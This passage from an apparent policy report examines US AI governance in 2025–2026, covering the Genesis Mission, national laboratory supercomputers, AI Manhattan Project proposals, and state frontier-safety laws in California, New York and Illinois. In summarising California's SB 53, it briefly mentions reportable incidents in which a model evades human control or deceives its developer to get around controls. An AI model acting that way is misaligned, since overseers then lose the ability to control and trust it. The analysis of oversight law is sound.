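The stake also took no authority from a civilian body, since the Commerce Department negotiated the deal and holds the shares. But it gave the department a conflict of interest. Commerce decides which AI chips American companies may export and tests AI models for danger, while owning billions of dollars' worth of shares in a company that profits when the AI industry grows.

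## Does the Genesis Mission make the national laboratories a home for frontier AI?

The Intel stake gave the government no AI models, but the Department of Energy is better equipped to build them because its national laboratories run three of the four fastest supercomputers in the public Top500 ranking. On 24 November 2025, Trump ordered the department to connect these machines with federal scientific data and AI models in a programme called the Genesis Mission. He described it as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", which built the first atomic bombs.

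A year later the comparison was a poor fit, because companies still trained and owned the leading models and the laboratories mainly used AI for research on subjects such as fusion and new materials. The Mission is mostly science policy, but it has a classified side, and in June 2026 Trump told the department to use it for national security as well.

### What Trump ordered

In the order, printed in the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), Trump told the Energy Secretary to build an "American Science and Security Platform". It has to bring together:

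- the laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud computing
- federal, open and privately owned scientific data, plus synthetic data from the department's own computers
- foundation models (large models that can be adapted to many tasks) for particular sciences
- AI agents that evaluate experiments and automate research
- robotic laboratories and manufacturing tools

A chemist looking for a better way to extract rare earths might have a model propose a thousand molecules, a supercomputer simulate them, and a robot make the best ten. The results would then go back into the model. Trump did not tell the department to build a general-purpose model like OpenAI's, or to test anyone else's models for danger.

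Trump put civilians in charge of the Genesis Mission. Energy Secretary Chris Wright is responsible for carrying out the order, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies. Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM, directs the Mission.

| Deadline | Task for the Energy Secretary |
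|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 national science and technology challenges |
| 22 February 2026 | Identify the computing available from government and industry |
| 24 March 2026 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add outside data |
| 22 July 2026 | Review the laboratories' capacity for experiments directed by AI |
| 21 August 2026 | Seek to demonstrate a first working version on at least one challenge |
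| 24 November 2026, then yearly | Report to the president |

The Department of Energy named 26 challenges in February, including expanding the electricity grid and discovering quantum algorithms, according to Executive Gov's *DOE Unveils 26 S&T AI Challenges Under Genesis Mission*. By July, it was promising selected research teams access to the platform. Trump did not require Energy Secretary Wright to publish the annual report or send it to Congress.

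The order requires Wright to set "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" for everyone who uses the platform, and it requires outside partners to follow rules on classification, privacy and export control. Trump left Wright to decide who owns discoveries, including inventions from AI-directed experiments. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that research teams typically keep their inventions, while the government gets the right to use them.

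Trump opened the Genesis Mission order with the language of rivalry, describing "a race for global technology dominance". But he declared no emergency, and he made the work depend on existing law and funding from Congress.

### Seventeen laboratories with two jobs

About 40,000 scientists work at the department's 17 national laboratories, according to El País' *Darío Gil, el español al frente del mayor programa científico de Trump* (2026). Several of the laboratories grew out of the Manhattan Project. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore still design nuclear weapons, and Sandia engineers many of the weapons' non-nuclear parts. These three belong to the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Most of the others, such as Fermilab and Argonne, do energy research and basic science and publish much of their work.

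The supercomputers are divided the same way. El Capitan, at Livermore, simulates nuclear weapons, which the United States last tested with a nuclear explosion in 1992. Outside scientists can compete for time on Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne.

The Genesis Mission includes both classified and unclassified work. Jamison (2026) explains in *The Genesis Mission* that the Pacific Northwest laboratory is developing AI for chemistry, biology and the electricity grid, while the NNSA concentrates on classified AI. The NNSA also plans two supercomputers with Nvidia chips at Los Alamos, one for classified work and one for open research (NNSA, 2026). Weapons laboratories have done classified computing for decades, so its presence in the Mission is weak evidence of securitization. Stronger evidence would be security rules spreading to research that used to be open. The order's vetting requirement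 could have that effect, depending on how strictly Wright applies it to unclassified projects.

### What the companies agreed to

In December 2025 the Department of Energy signed memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations. They included Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the four developers with Pentagon contracts, as well as Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Palantir. According to the department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025), the organisations had either expressed interest in the Mission or already had related projects with the laboratories. The department was also asking companies for proposals under a separate heading, "Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security".

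OpenAI told FedScoop that it wanted more researchers at the laboratories to use frontier models. This would make the laboratories customers of AI companies rather than rivals. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) likewise reported that the Mission would need access to Silicon Valley's large AI supercomputers to speed up research as planned.

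Anthropic's memorandum did not protect it after the company fell out with the president. In February 2026, Trump told every federal agency, including the Energy Department, to stop using Anthropic's technology.

The companies' contributions have grown quickly. In July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) reported more than $800 million in commitments from a consortium of the 17 laboratories, five NNSA plants and sites, and 41 outside organisations. By November industry had committed $2.5 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Much of this comes as computing time and access to models, and a company that values these at its normal prices may spend much less than the stated amount.

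### What Congress paid for

The Department of Energy announced $320 million for AI development in December 2025 and a $293 million competition for research teams the following March. The competition drew more than 5,000 proposals. *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists the first 278 winners, including 168 teams led by universities, 87 led by national laboratories and 19 led by companies. The largest project, worth $60 million over three years, aims to deliver nuclear plants faster and more safely and make them cheaper to run.

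In October the department added 12 larger projects, worth an average of about $13 million each, and six smaller ones. It put the first-year total at 297 projects. The larger ones cover subjects such as RNA, geothermal energy, particle physics and quantum computing, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). By then the department was calling all of this work "Super Intelligence", Trump's new term for AI, even though it included specialised scientific tools such as a model that predicts the shape of RNA.

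FedScoop also reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion. Agencies can commit research money they already have, so this is not necessarily new spending.

For the 2027 budget year, both chambers of Congress rejected the administration's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft in November proposed capping spending on Genesis work across three offices at about $467.8 million. In early December the department was still running on temporary funding due to expire on the 11th. Gil told FedScoop that the Mission was "limited by funding".

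### Where frontier training takes place

In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced two AI supercomputers at Argonne, to be built with help from Nvidia and Oracle. In *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025), the department promised that scientists would use them to train "new frontier models" for open science. This is the clearest official statement that the laboratories might make such models themselves. The table compares the main machines with Colossus, xAI's cluster in Memphis.

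| Machine | Owner or site | AI chips | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | More than 4,000 from AMD | Open since November 2026 |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 from Nvidia | Planned for 2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 from Nvidia | No delivery date announced |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | From AMD | Due in 2028 |
| Colossus | xAI | 100,000 from Nvidia in 2024, about 200,000 a year later | In use since 2024 |

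Lux and Discovery are part of a $1 billion deal with AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*. ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* gave an estimate of the first half of 2026 for Equinox. But TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* described Lux that November as the first Genesis supercomputer to go live, which suggests that Equinox was late.

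The laboratories' high Top500 rankings are a poor guide to their strength in AI. The list measures speed at very precise arithmetic, which suits physical simulations, while developers train AI models with faster, less precise arithmetic. Companies also don't have to enter their AI clusters.

Lux's peak speed for AI training is 20 exaflops, or 2 × 10^19 operations a second. Large training runs often achieve about 40% of a machine's peak. At that rate, Lux would need roughly 145 days to complete 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold Biden set in 2023. But the Mission gets only half of the machine's time and AMD gets the rest, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500*. The same run would therefore take the Mission most of a year and leave no time on Lux for other Genesis projects.

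On the same assumptions, however, Solstice's 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips could complete 10^26 operations in about a week. That would let the laboratories carry out a serious training run, although private clusters are growing too.

The obstacle is money. In July 2026 Argonne asked industry for help with a national supercomputing centre of 100,000 chips, with Nvidia as the main supplier. This is probably Solstice under a new name, since the site, supplier and number of chips match. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that the first phase would need at least $6 billion of private investment over 18 months, nearly 13 times the Senate's proposed ceiling for the Mission's annual budget. Investors contributing that much will expect a share of the computing time, and Argonne has already asked which organisations might want to reserve some.

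So frontier training takes place in private data centres, and in late 2026 the laboratories had no machine of comparable size.

### Two proposals for an AI Manhattan Project

Trump's comparison had a precedent in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made an AI Manhattan Project the first recommendation of its annual report. The commission wanted Congress to fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

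The commission's first main proposal was for Congress to give the executive branch authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. Its second was for the Defense Secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority under the Defense Production Act. A chipmaker with both a DX-rated order and an ordinary customer's order would have to fill the rated one first.

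Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a more detailed forecast that June in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought no startup could protect such a technology from Chinese spies, and no private chief executive should command what would amount to a decisive weapon. He expected companies to join a national effort more or less voluntarily, perhaps through something like defence contracts, rather than be formally seized. He also expected a few hundred leading researchers to move to a secure site.

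| | Commission (2024) | Aschenbrenner (2024) | Genesis Mission (late 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who trains the leading models? | Companies under government contracts | A joint project of companies and the state | Companies, independently |
| Who owns them? | Left open | Perhaps a joint venture, under state control | Companies |
| Who pays? | Congress, through long contracts | Congress and companies, with trillions of dollars invested | Investors and customers; Congress pays for research that uses AI |
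| How secret is the work? | Left open | Highly classified | Mostly open science, with a classified part |

The Genesis Mission differs from Aschenbrenner's project on all four points. It also differs greatly from the commission's proposal, because Trump neither asked the laboratories to build AGI nor gave AI orders priority over other customers' orders.

This does not refute Aschenbrenner, since the date he forecast has not yet arrived. But the events of 2026 that most resemble his forecast, such as the classified tests of models' hacking abilities and the export controls on Anthropic's models, happened outside the Mission. In NSPM-11, the national security memorandum of June 2026, Trump also told security agencies and the Energy Department to help willing companies protect their most advanced AI. This help may include vetting staff and guarding data centres. Aschenbrenner thought this kind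 of security would require a government project, but Trump offered it to companies that remain private.

Such projects also face a strategic objection. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that China would respond if the United States openly tried to gain permanent superiority. It might sabotage the project or speed up its own. Trump's programme is far more modest, but the wording of his executive order carries some of this risk because foreign governments read it too.

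### Science policy or a reserve of state power?

Gil thinks people pay too much attention to the AI in the Genesis Mission. In FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, he stressed that "it's AI for something — for science, for engineering". The awards support his view. The department chose them by merit review, universities lead about 60% of the first group, and most of the topics could appear in an ordinary research budget.

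Much of the debate about the Mission is also the usual debate about science funding. Trump's budget request for 2027 would have cut the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of basic research, from $8.8 billion to $4 billion. Asad Ramzanali, a science official under Biden, told Liu that Genesis was worthwhile but no substitute for the foundation's work (Liu, 2026, *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). In November, Gil denied reports that his office was diverting research funds to the Mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

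Members of the administration have also compared the Mission to the Apollo programme, as McKenzie (2025) reported. Apollo is the better comparison because rivalry with the Soviet Union motivated the programme, but a civilian agency ran it, largely in public view.

The technology writer Enrique Dans disagrees. In *Genesis* (2026), he calls the Mission power politics rather than conventional science policy, because whoever transforms scientific research with AI will control how new industries emerge. He is right about the motive, but governments have long funded science to compete with each other. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai groups the Mission with Trump's two AI directives of June 2026 as part of a growing government role on security grounds. That grouping overstates what the Mission does, since the Department of Energy gained no authority over any company's models.

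NSPM-11, a White House memorandum, is better evidence that the Mission's purpose could change. In it, Trump told the Energy Secretary to work with other agencies "through the Genesis Mission" on AI for national security. The memorandum also called for a plan for high-security AI computing centres by 3 September 2026, and for agencies to start sharing data and models across secure networks by 3 October. Trump gave a science programme an explicit security task in less than seven months, without a vote in Congress. A later president could use the same method to go further, such as by reserving more of the computing for classified work or tightening the vetting of users.

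Such a president would inherit staff who can train large models, rare scientific data and sites that already handle nuclear secrets. These would matter most in a dispute like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic, because a government with a good model of its own could reject a supplier's terms without losing much. However, under NSPM-11, security agencies are to adapt commercial or open-source AI first, and to develop their own only where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable.

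Owning supercomputers would also give a president no authority over OpenAI or Google. The administration's strongest intervention in 2026, blocking Anthropic's models, relied on export controls and did not need the laboratories. Most of the chips and experienced researchers are in private companies, and the Genesis order does not give a president the legal powers to direct those companies that taking over frontier training would require.

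## Do state AI laws show that civilian oversight survived?

State laws are the best evidence against a general drift away from civilian oversight of AI. Between September 2025 and July 2026, California, New York and Illinois passed laws that require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. These duties are mandatory, unlike federal testing, and civilian officials enforce them in the ordinary courts.

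The laws also have limits. They do not set up state testing of models, let a state block a release because a model is dangerous, or cover the federal government's own lawful use of AI. President Trump has been trying to override state AI laws since December 2025, but as of early December 2026 Congress had not passed a statute to do so.

### California's SB 53

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and asked a group of experts to propose a framework for frontier models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) traces the new bill to that veto and records that it had passed the state Senate 37–0. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. In a statement quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he argued that California should help shape AI policy elsewhere, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal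 framework".

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations (the reporting threshold under Biden), including any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, meaning those that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The law deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control.

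A large developer must:

- publish a framework explaining how it identifies dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model, protects its weights and manages the risks of using it internally
- review the framework every year, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days
- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators
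- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months

All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most kinds of incident count only if people have been hurt, so a developer would not have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody was injured. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls. This counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

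SB 53 gives special protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of these incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible colleagues. Large developers must also offer them an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Only the state's general whistleblower law protects engineers who do other work.

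The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as large, so the fine alone is a weak deterrent. But a developer also violates the law if it fails to follow its own framework. If it publishes a promise to test every model for biological risks and then skips the tests, the state can take it to court over what used to be a voluntary commitment. The developer can still weaken the promise, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

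Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes this approach as starting with structured transparency and gathering the evidence that later regulation would need. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the definitions of the models and developers covered.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter bill. According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, the earlier version would have barred developers from releasing a model they judged to pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as 100 serious injuries. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones.

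Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, days after Trump ordered his officials to challenge state AI laws. She signed a narrower final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Legislators had dropped the ban on dangerous releases and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. They also replaced computing power with revenue, the measure California uses, in the definition of a "large" developer, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

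The final version of New York's act, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, is tougher than SB 53 in other respects. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises New York's banks and insurers, will receive the reports and can write further rules. Large developers must register with the office, disclose their main owners and pay its costs. However, the act has no whistleblower section.

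Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It was the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the state Senate's version of the bill (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), a large developer must hire an auditor each year from 2028. The auditor must have expertise in frontier safety and no financial interest in the company, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may keep them on its premises and forbid note-taking. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions.

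The auditor checks whether the company follows its framework and has sound internal controls. It does not judge whether a model is safe, so a company that followed a weak framework could pass.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | In stages, January 2027 and January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
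| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

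These three states have influence well beyond their borders. Lawmakers estimate that the states make up about 40% of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that they have set "a de facto national compliance standard", because developers release the same models across the country. Frameworks posted on company websites are also just as useful to readers in other states.

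### Where the information goes

Much of this resembles the ordinary regulation of banks or listed companies, with published disclosures, outside auditors, protected whistleblowers and fines that a court must approve. The confidential reports are different because only New York sends them to a business regulator. California sends them to the agency that coordinates its response to wildfires and earthquakes, and Illinois sends them to one that combines emergency management with homeland security.

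All three legislatures exempted these reports from public-records law. California also limits access to the summaries on internal use to staff with "a specific need to know", a phrase commonly used in classified work. Its legislators argued that publishing the reports could threaten public safety or hamper incident response. State officials may also pass incident reports to the federal government, so some could reach the security agencies.

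The state laws show a mild sign of securitization on the classification test. But the emergency agencies gain no emergency powers over developers. They receive, review and forward reports, and must give state leaders anonymised totals every year.

The state laws are clearer evidence against securitization when judged by the type of legal instrument used. Biden had used a defence statute to impose a reporting duty. California put a similar duty into its business code after a veto, an expert report and public hearings, and made much of the information public. Ordinary law could therefore impose such a duty, at least once a legislature was willing to pass it.

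The states kept less of the broad idea of safety that the federal government had in 2023. The catastrophic risks in all three laws are weapons, cyberattacks, other grave crimes and loss of control. They do not include discrimination or privacy, which NSM-25 had also mentioned. California, New York and Illinois thus gave civilian officials a role in addressing the dangers that most interest security agencies, and left the rest of the older agenda to other laws.

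### The moratorium and the executive order

The first attempt to stop state AI laws failed before a governor had signed any of these three. In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into Trump's main budget bill, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The vote doesn't show why the moratorium had so little support by the end, because a senator who wanted to protect state laws on child safety or deepfakes would have voted the same way as one who wanted rules for frontier models.

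That autumn House Republican leaders tried to add preemption, meaning federal law overriding state law, to the annual defence bill, but left it out in December. Their choice of bill is poor evidence that they saw state laws as a military problem, because Congress passes a defence bill every year and members often attach measures to it that might fail alone.

Trump then acted without Congress. A president cannot repeal state laws by decree, so in the order of 11 December, printed in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he told federal agencies to put pressure on the states:

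- The attorney general had 30 days to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws.
- States on the list would lose some federal broadband money, namely what remained after paying for the networks themselves.
- Other agencies had to consider withholding grants from states unless they agreed not to enforce such laws.
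- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when federal consumer law overrides state rules that make AI models alter truthful answers.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

The last of these was the most direct threat to SB 53, which consists largely of reporting duties. But the commission did not have to begin until the Commerce Department had published its list. The list was due on 11 March 2026, and the department had still not released it when Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* appeared that spring.

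Trump also asked his advisers to draft a law for Congress. He told them not to propose overriding state laws on child safety or on a state's own use of AI, or most state rules on data centres. On 20 March the White House published a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

### National security or business costs?

Trump opened the December order by linking American leadership in AI to "national and economic security" and describing "a race with adversaries for supremacy". He did not name China or claim that any state law had helped a rival.

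His detailed complaints were instead that 50 sets of rules burden companies, especially start-ups, that some states force "ideological bias" into models, and that some regulate business beyond their borders. The legal grounds he suggested were interstate commerce, existing federal regulations and free speech. He used no emergency or defence law. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a summary for the public, likewise began with a complaint about an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime".

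Industry has also argued mainly from costs. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including roughly $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on the CCIA's assumptions. The CCIA also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, which lends some support to the complaint about a patchwork of laws.

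Neither argument works well against SB 53. Its heavier duties begin at $500 million in revenue, so they don't apply to nearly all start-ups. Large developers had already begun publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so it is hard to see how requiring them to continue could lose a race with China. The cost argument is stronger against laws like Colorado's, which covered every business using AI to make decisions.

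The preemption campaign contains only a weak securitizing move, because Trump invoked a dangerous rival to make the matter urgent but then argued for ordinary deregulation. His method raises more concern than his language about whether he followed ordinary rules, since he threatened to withhold money from states for keeping laws that Congress had declined to override.

### Colorado's law

Colorado passed the only state AI law that Trump named in the order. The law required developers and users of AI to guard against discrimination in decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and on 24 April 2026 the federal government joined the case.

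When it announced this, the Justice Department claimed that laws like Colorado's "threaten national and economic security". In court, though, it relied on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, objecting that the law exempted algorithms meant to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. The department did not answer when a reporter asked whether the lawsuit was part of the work Trump had ordered, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Jenner & Block thought it could well be.

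No court ruled on the claim. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law that relies mainly on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's complaint that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado had already postponed the original law in 2025, so the lawsuits were probably not the only reason the state backed away from it.

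On 1 July the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to override state law. A policy statement explains how an agency interprets the law but does not bind judges, so the proposal may matter more as a warning to state legislators than in court.

Colorado's experience is less encouraging than that of the other states. Its civilian rules about discrimination became weaker, as they had in the federal government and the UK institute, while rules about catastrophe spread.

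### Congress after the midterms

Congress is arguing less about whether to override state laws and more about how much to put in their place. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill that would override some state laws for three years. A safety group objected that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

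They introduced the bill on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and it would bar states from placing new obligations on them for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. At the very least, the ban would have stopped other states from copying those laws.

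Trahan has since changed her position, proposing "floor preemption" in an outline of 19 November. Under this approach, a state law survives if it protects people more than the federal law does. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. Someone would still have to decide which law is more protective in cases where one has a shorter deadline and the other a broader definition of an incident. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

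The November elections strengthened her position. Democrats won majorities in both chambers and will hold 30 of the 50 governorships. Some Republicans also oppose broad preemption. At a debate in Washington on 1 December, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia criticised the three-year override because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He plans to reintroduce his bill, which would require safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

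CCIA president Matt Schruers answered that companies need one consistent standard and that conflicting rules hurt small businesses most. His group had made a similar argument in Connecticut, where it asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it in 2026.

But even defenders of the states would give up part of what California has done. Fiefia wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. The National Governors Association took a similar view on 22 November, when it asked Congress to leave states in charge of how people use AI in areas they already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. If Congress followed this advice, responsibility for frontier safety would return to the federal government, and whether it stayed under civilian control would depend on which agency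 Congress chose.

### What the states cannot reach

State law does not apply to most of the federal events that suggest securitization. All three legislatures excluded "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk. If a military unit lawfully used a model to shut down an enemy's power grid, the damage would not count under those definitions, however large.

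Under another exception, California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a Pentagon contract forbade a company to reveal failures on classified systems, for example, the contract would override the company's duty to report an incident to the state. Trump has told security agencies to impose new terms on AI suppliers, so this exception could grow without any vote in California.

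But the states regulate the same companies that supply the Pentagon. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI easily exceed the revenue threshold, so they must publicly explain how they protect their weights and manage the models their own staff use, whoever their customers are. When a military model is adapted from a commercial one, outsiders can also learn something about it from the commercial model's published risk assessment. They learn much less if the developer has removed safeguards or trained the model further on secret data.

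State law could bring some openness to the federal early-access scheme of June 2026. Under SB 53, a developer need not publish anything when it gives the National Security Agency a model to evaluate, because that does not count as deployment. Giving the model to banks and power companies for their own use probably does count, and the developer would then have to publish its summary of catastrophic risks, perhaps weeks before the public could use the model. It could redact details to protect national security, but would have to describe and justify the redactions as far as security allowed.

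State AI laws therefore preserve civilian oversight of how a company builds and guards its models, but not of what the government does with them. For example, a safety engineer could tell California's attorney general that her employer had skipped its own tests for biological dangers, but she could not lawfully hand over the results of a classified National Security Agency test, even if they revealed such a danger.

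## Could deregulation or industrial policy explain these events better?

Deregulation and industrial policy better explain most of the events of 2025. President Trump lifted regulatory requirements on AI companies, took shares in a chipmaker and funded scientific research, none of which required him to treat AI as a threat to the nation's survival. But neither explanation accounts for several decisions of 2026, when officials blocked an American company's models and let an intelligence agency choose which models the government should ask to see early.

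Each explanation would lead us to expect different policies. A government that mainly wants to deregulate will impose fewer duties on companies and weaken the public bodies that oversee them. Industrial policy would involve subsidies, public ownership and help for exporters. Securitization would involve more secrecy, exceptional powers and a shift of authority to security agencies.

### The case for deregulation

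Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179 to undo what officials had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). His science adviser, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and the national security adviser had to review every rule, directive and policy that had resulted from Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered America's "global AI dominance", and grant all available exemptions until they had finished. Trump did not replace the old duties with new ones or give any security agency power over companies.

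Vice President JD Vance took the same message abroad on 11 February (*JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He said he had come to discuss "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He also warned that large companies often ask for safety rules that protect them from smaller rivals. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market R Street Institute, praised the speech for rejecting European-style precaution.

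Vance's point about large companies is a reasonable objection to rules that every developer must follow. It is a weaker objection to Biden's reporting requirement, because the Commerce Department had estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. A start-up without a very large training run or computing cluster would have had nothing to report.

Vance's speech promoted industrial policy as well as deregulation. He promised that the most powerful AI systems would be built in the United States with American chips. He also accused authoritarian regimes of using stolen AI to strengthen their military intelligence and surveillance, and promised to block them, but he spent less than two of his fifteen and a half minutes on these foreign threats.

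The White House combined the same three policies in *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025. McDermott's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* notes that the plan's goals are not binding. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds a "clear deregulatory stance" in the first and longest of the plan's three parts. According to AGORA's text of the *2025 AI Action Plan*, the White House wanted agencies to repeal rules that unnecessarily hindered AI, and to review every Federal Trade Commission investigation begun under Biden for theories of liability that burdened AI. It also wanted NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks.

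Deregulation does not explain two parts of the plan well. The White House gave CAISI a role in more than a dozen recommendations, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to weaken the centre, though the centre never received the funding to match. The White House also proposed a new requirement that federally funded research institutions buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. The government would enforce this requirement rather than rely on assurances.

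Trump called technological dominance a "national security imperative" in the preamble to the action plan (Washington Examiner, *Trump rolls out ‘Winning the AI Race’ action plan*), but the plan relied mainly on removing rules. Klare explains that the White House saw AI as a race, primarily with China, and thought a hands-off policy was the best way to win it. Because Trump used security language to justify deregulation, that language is almost useless for choosing between the explanations.

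### What industrial policy explains

Industrial policy explains much of the rest of the Action Plan. The White House wanted faster permits for data centres and chip factories, and offered federal land for data centres and their power plants. It also planned to help groups of companies sell complete packages of American chips, models and applications abroad, with support from bodies such as the Export-Import Bank.

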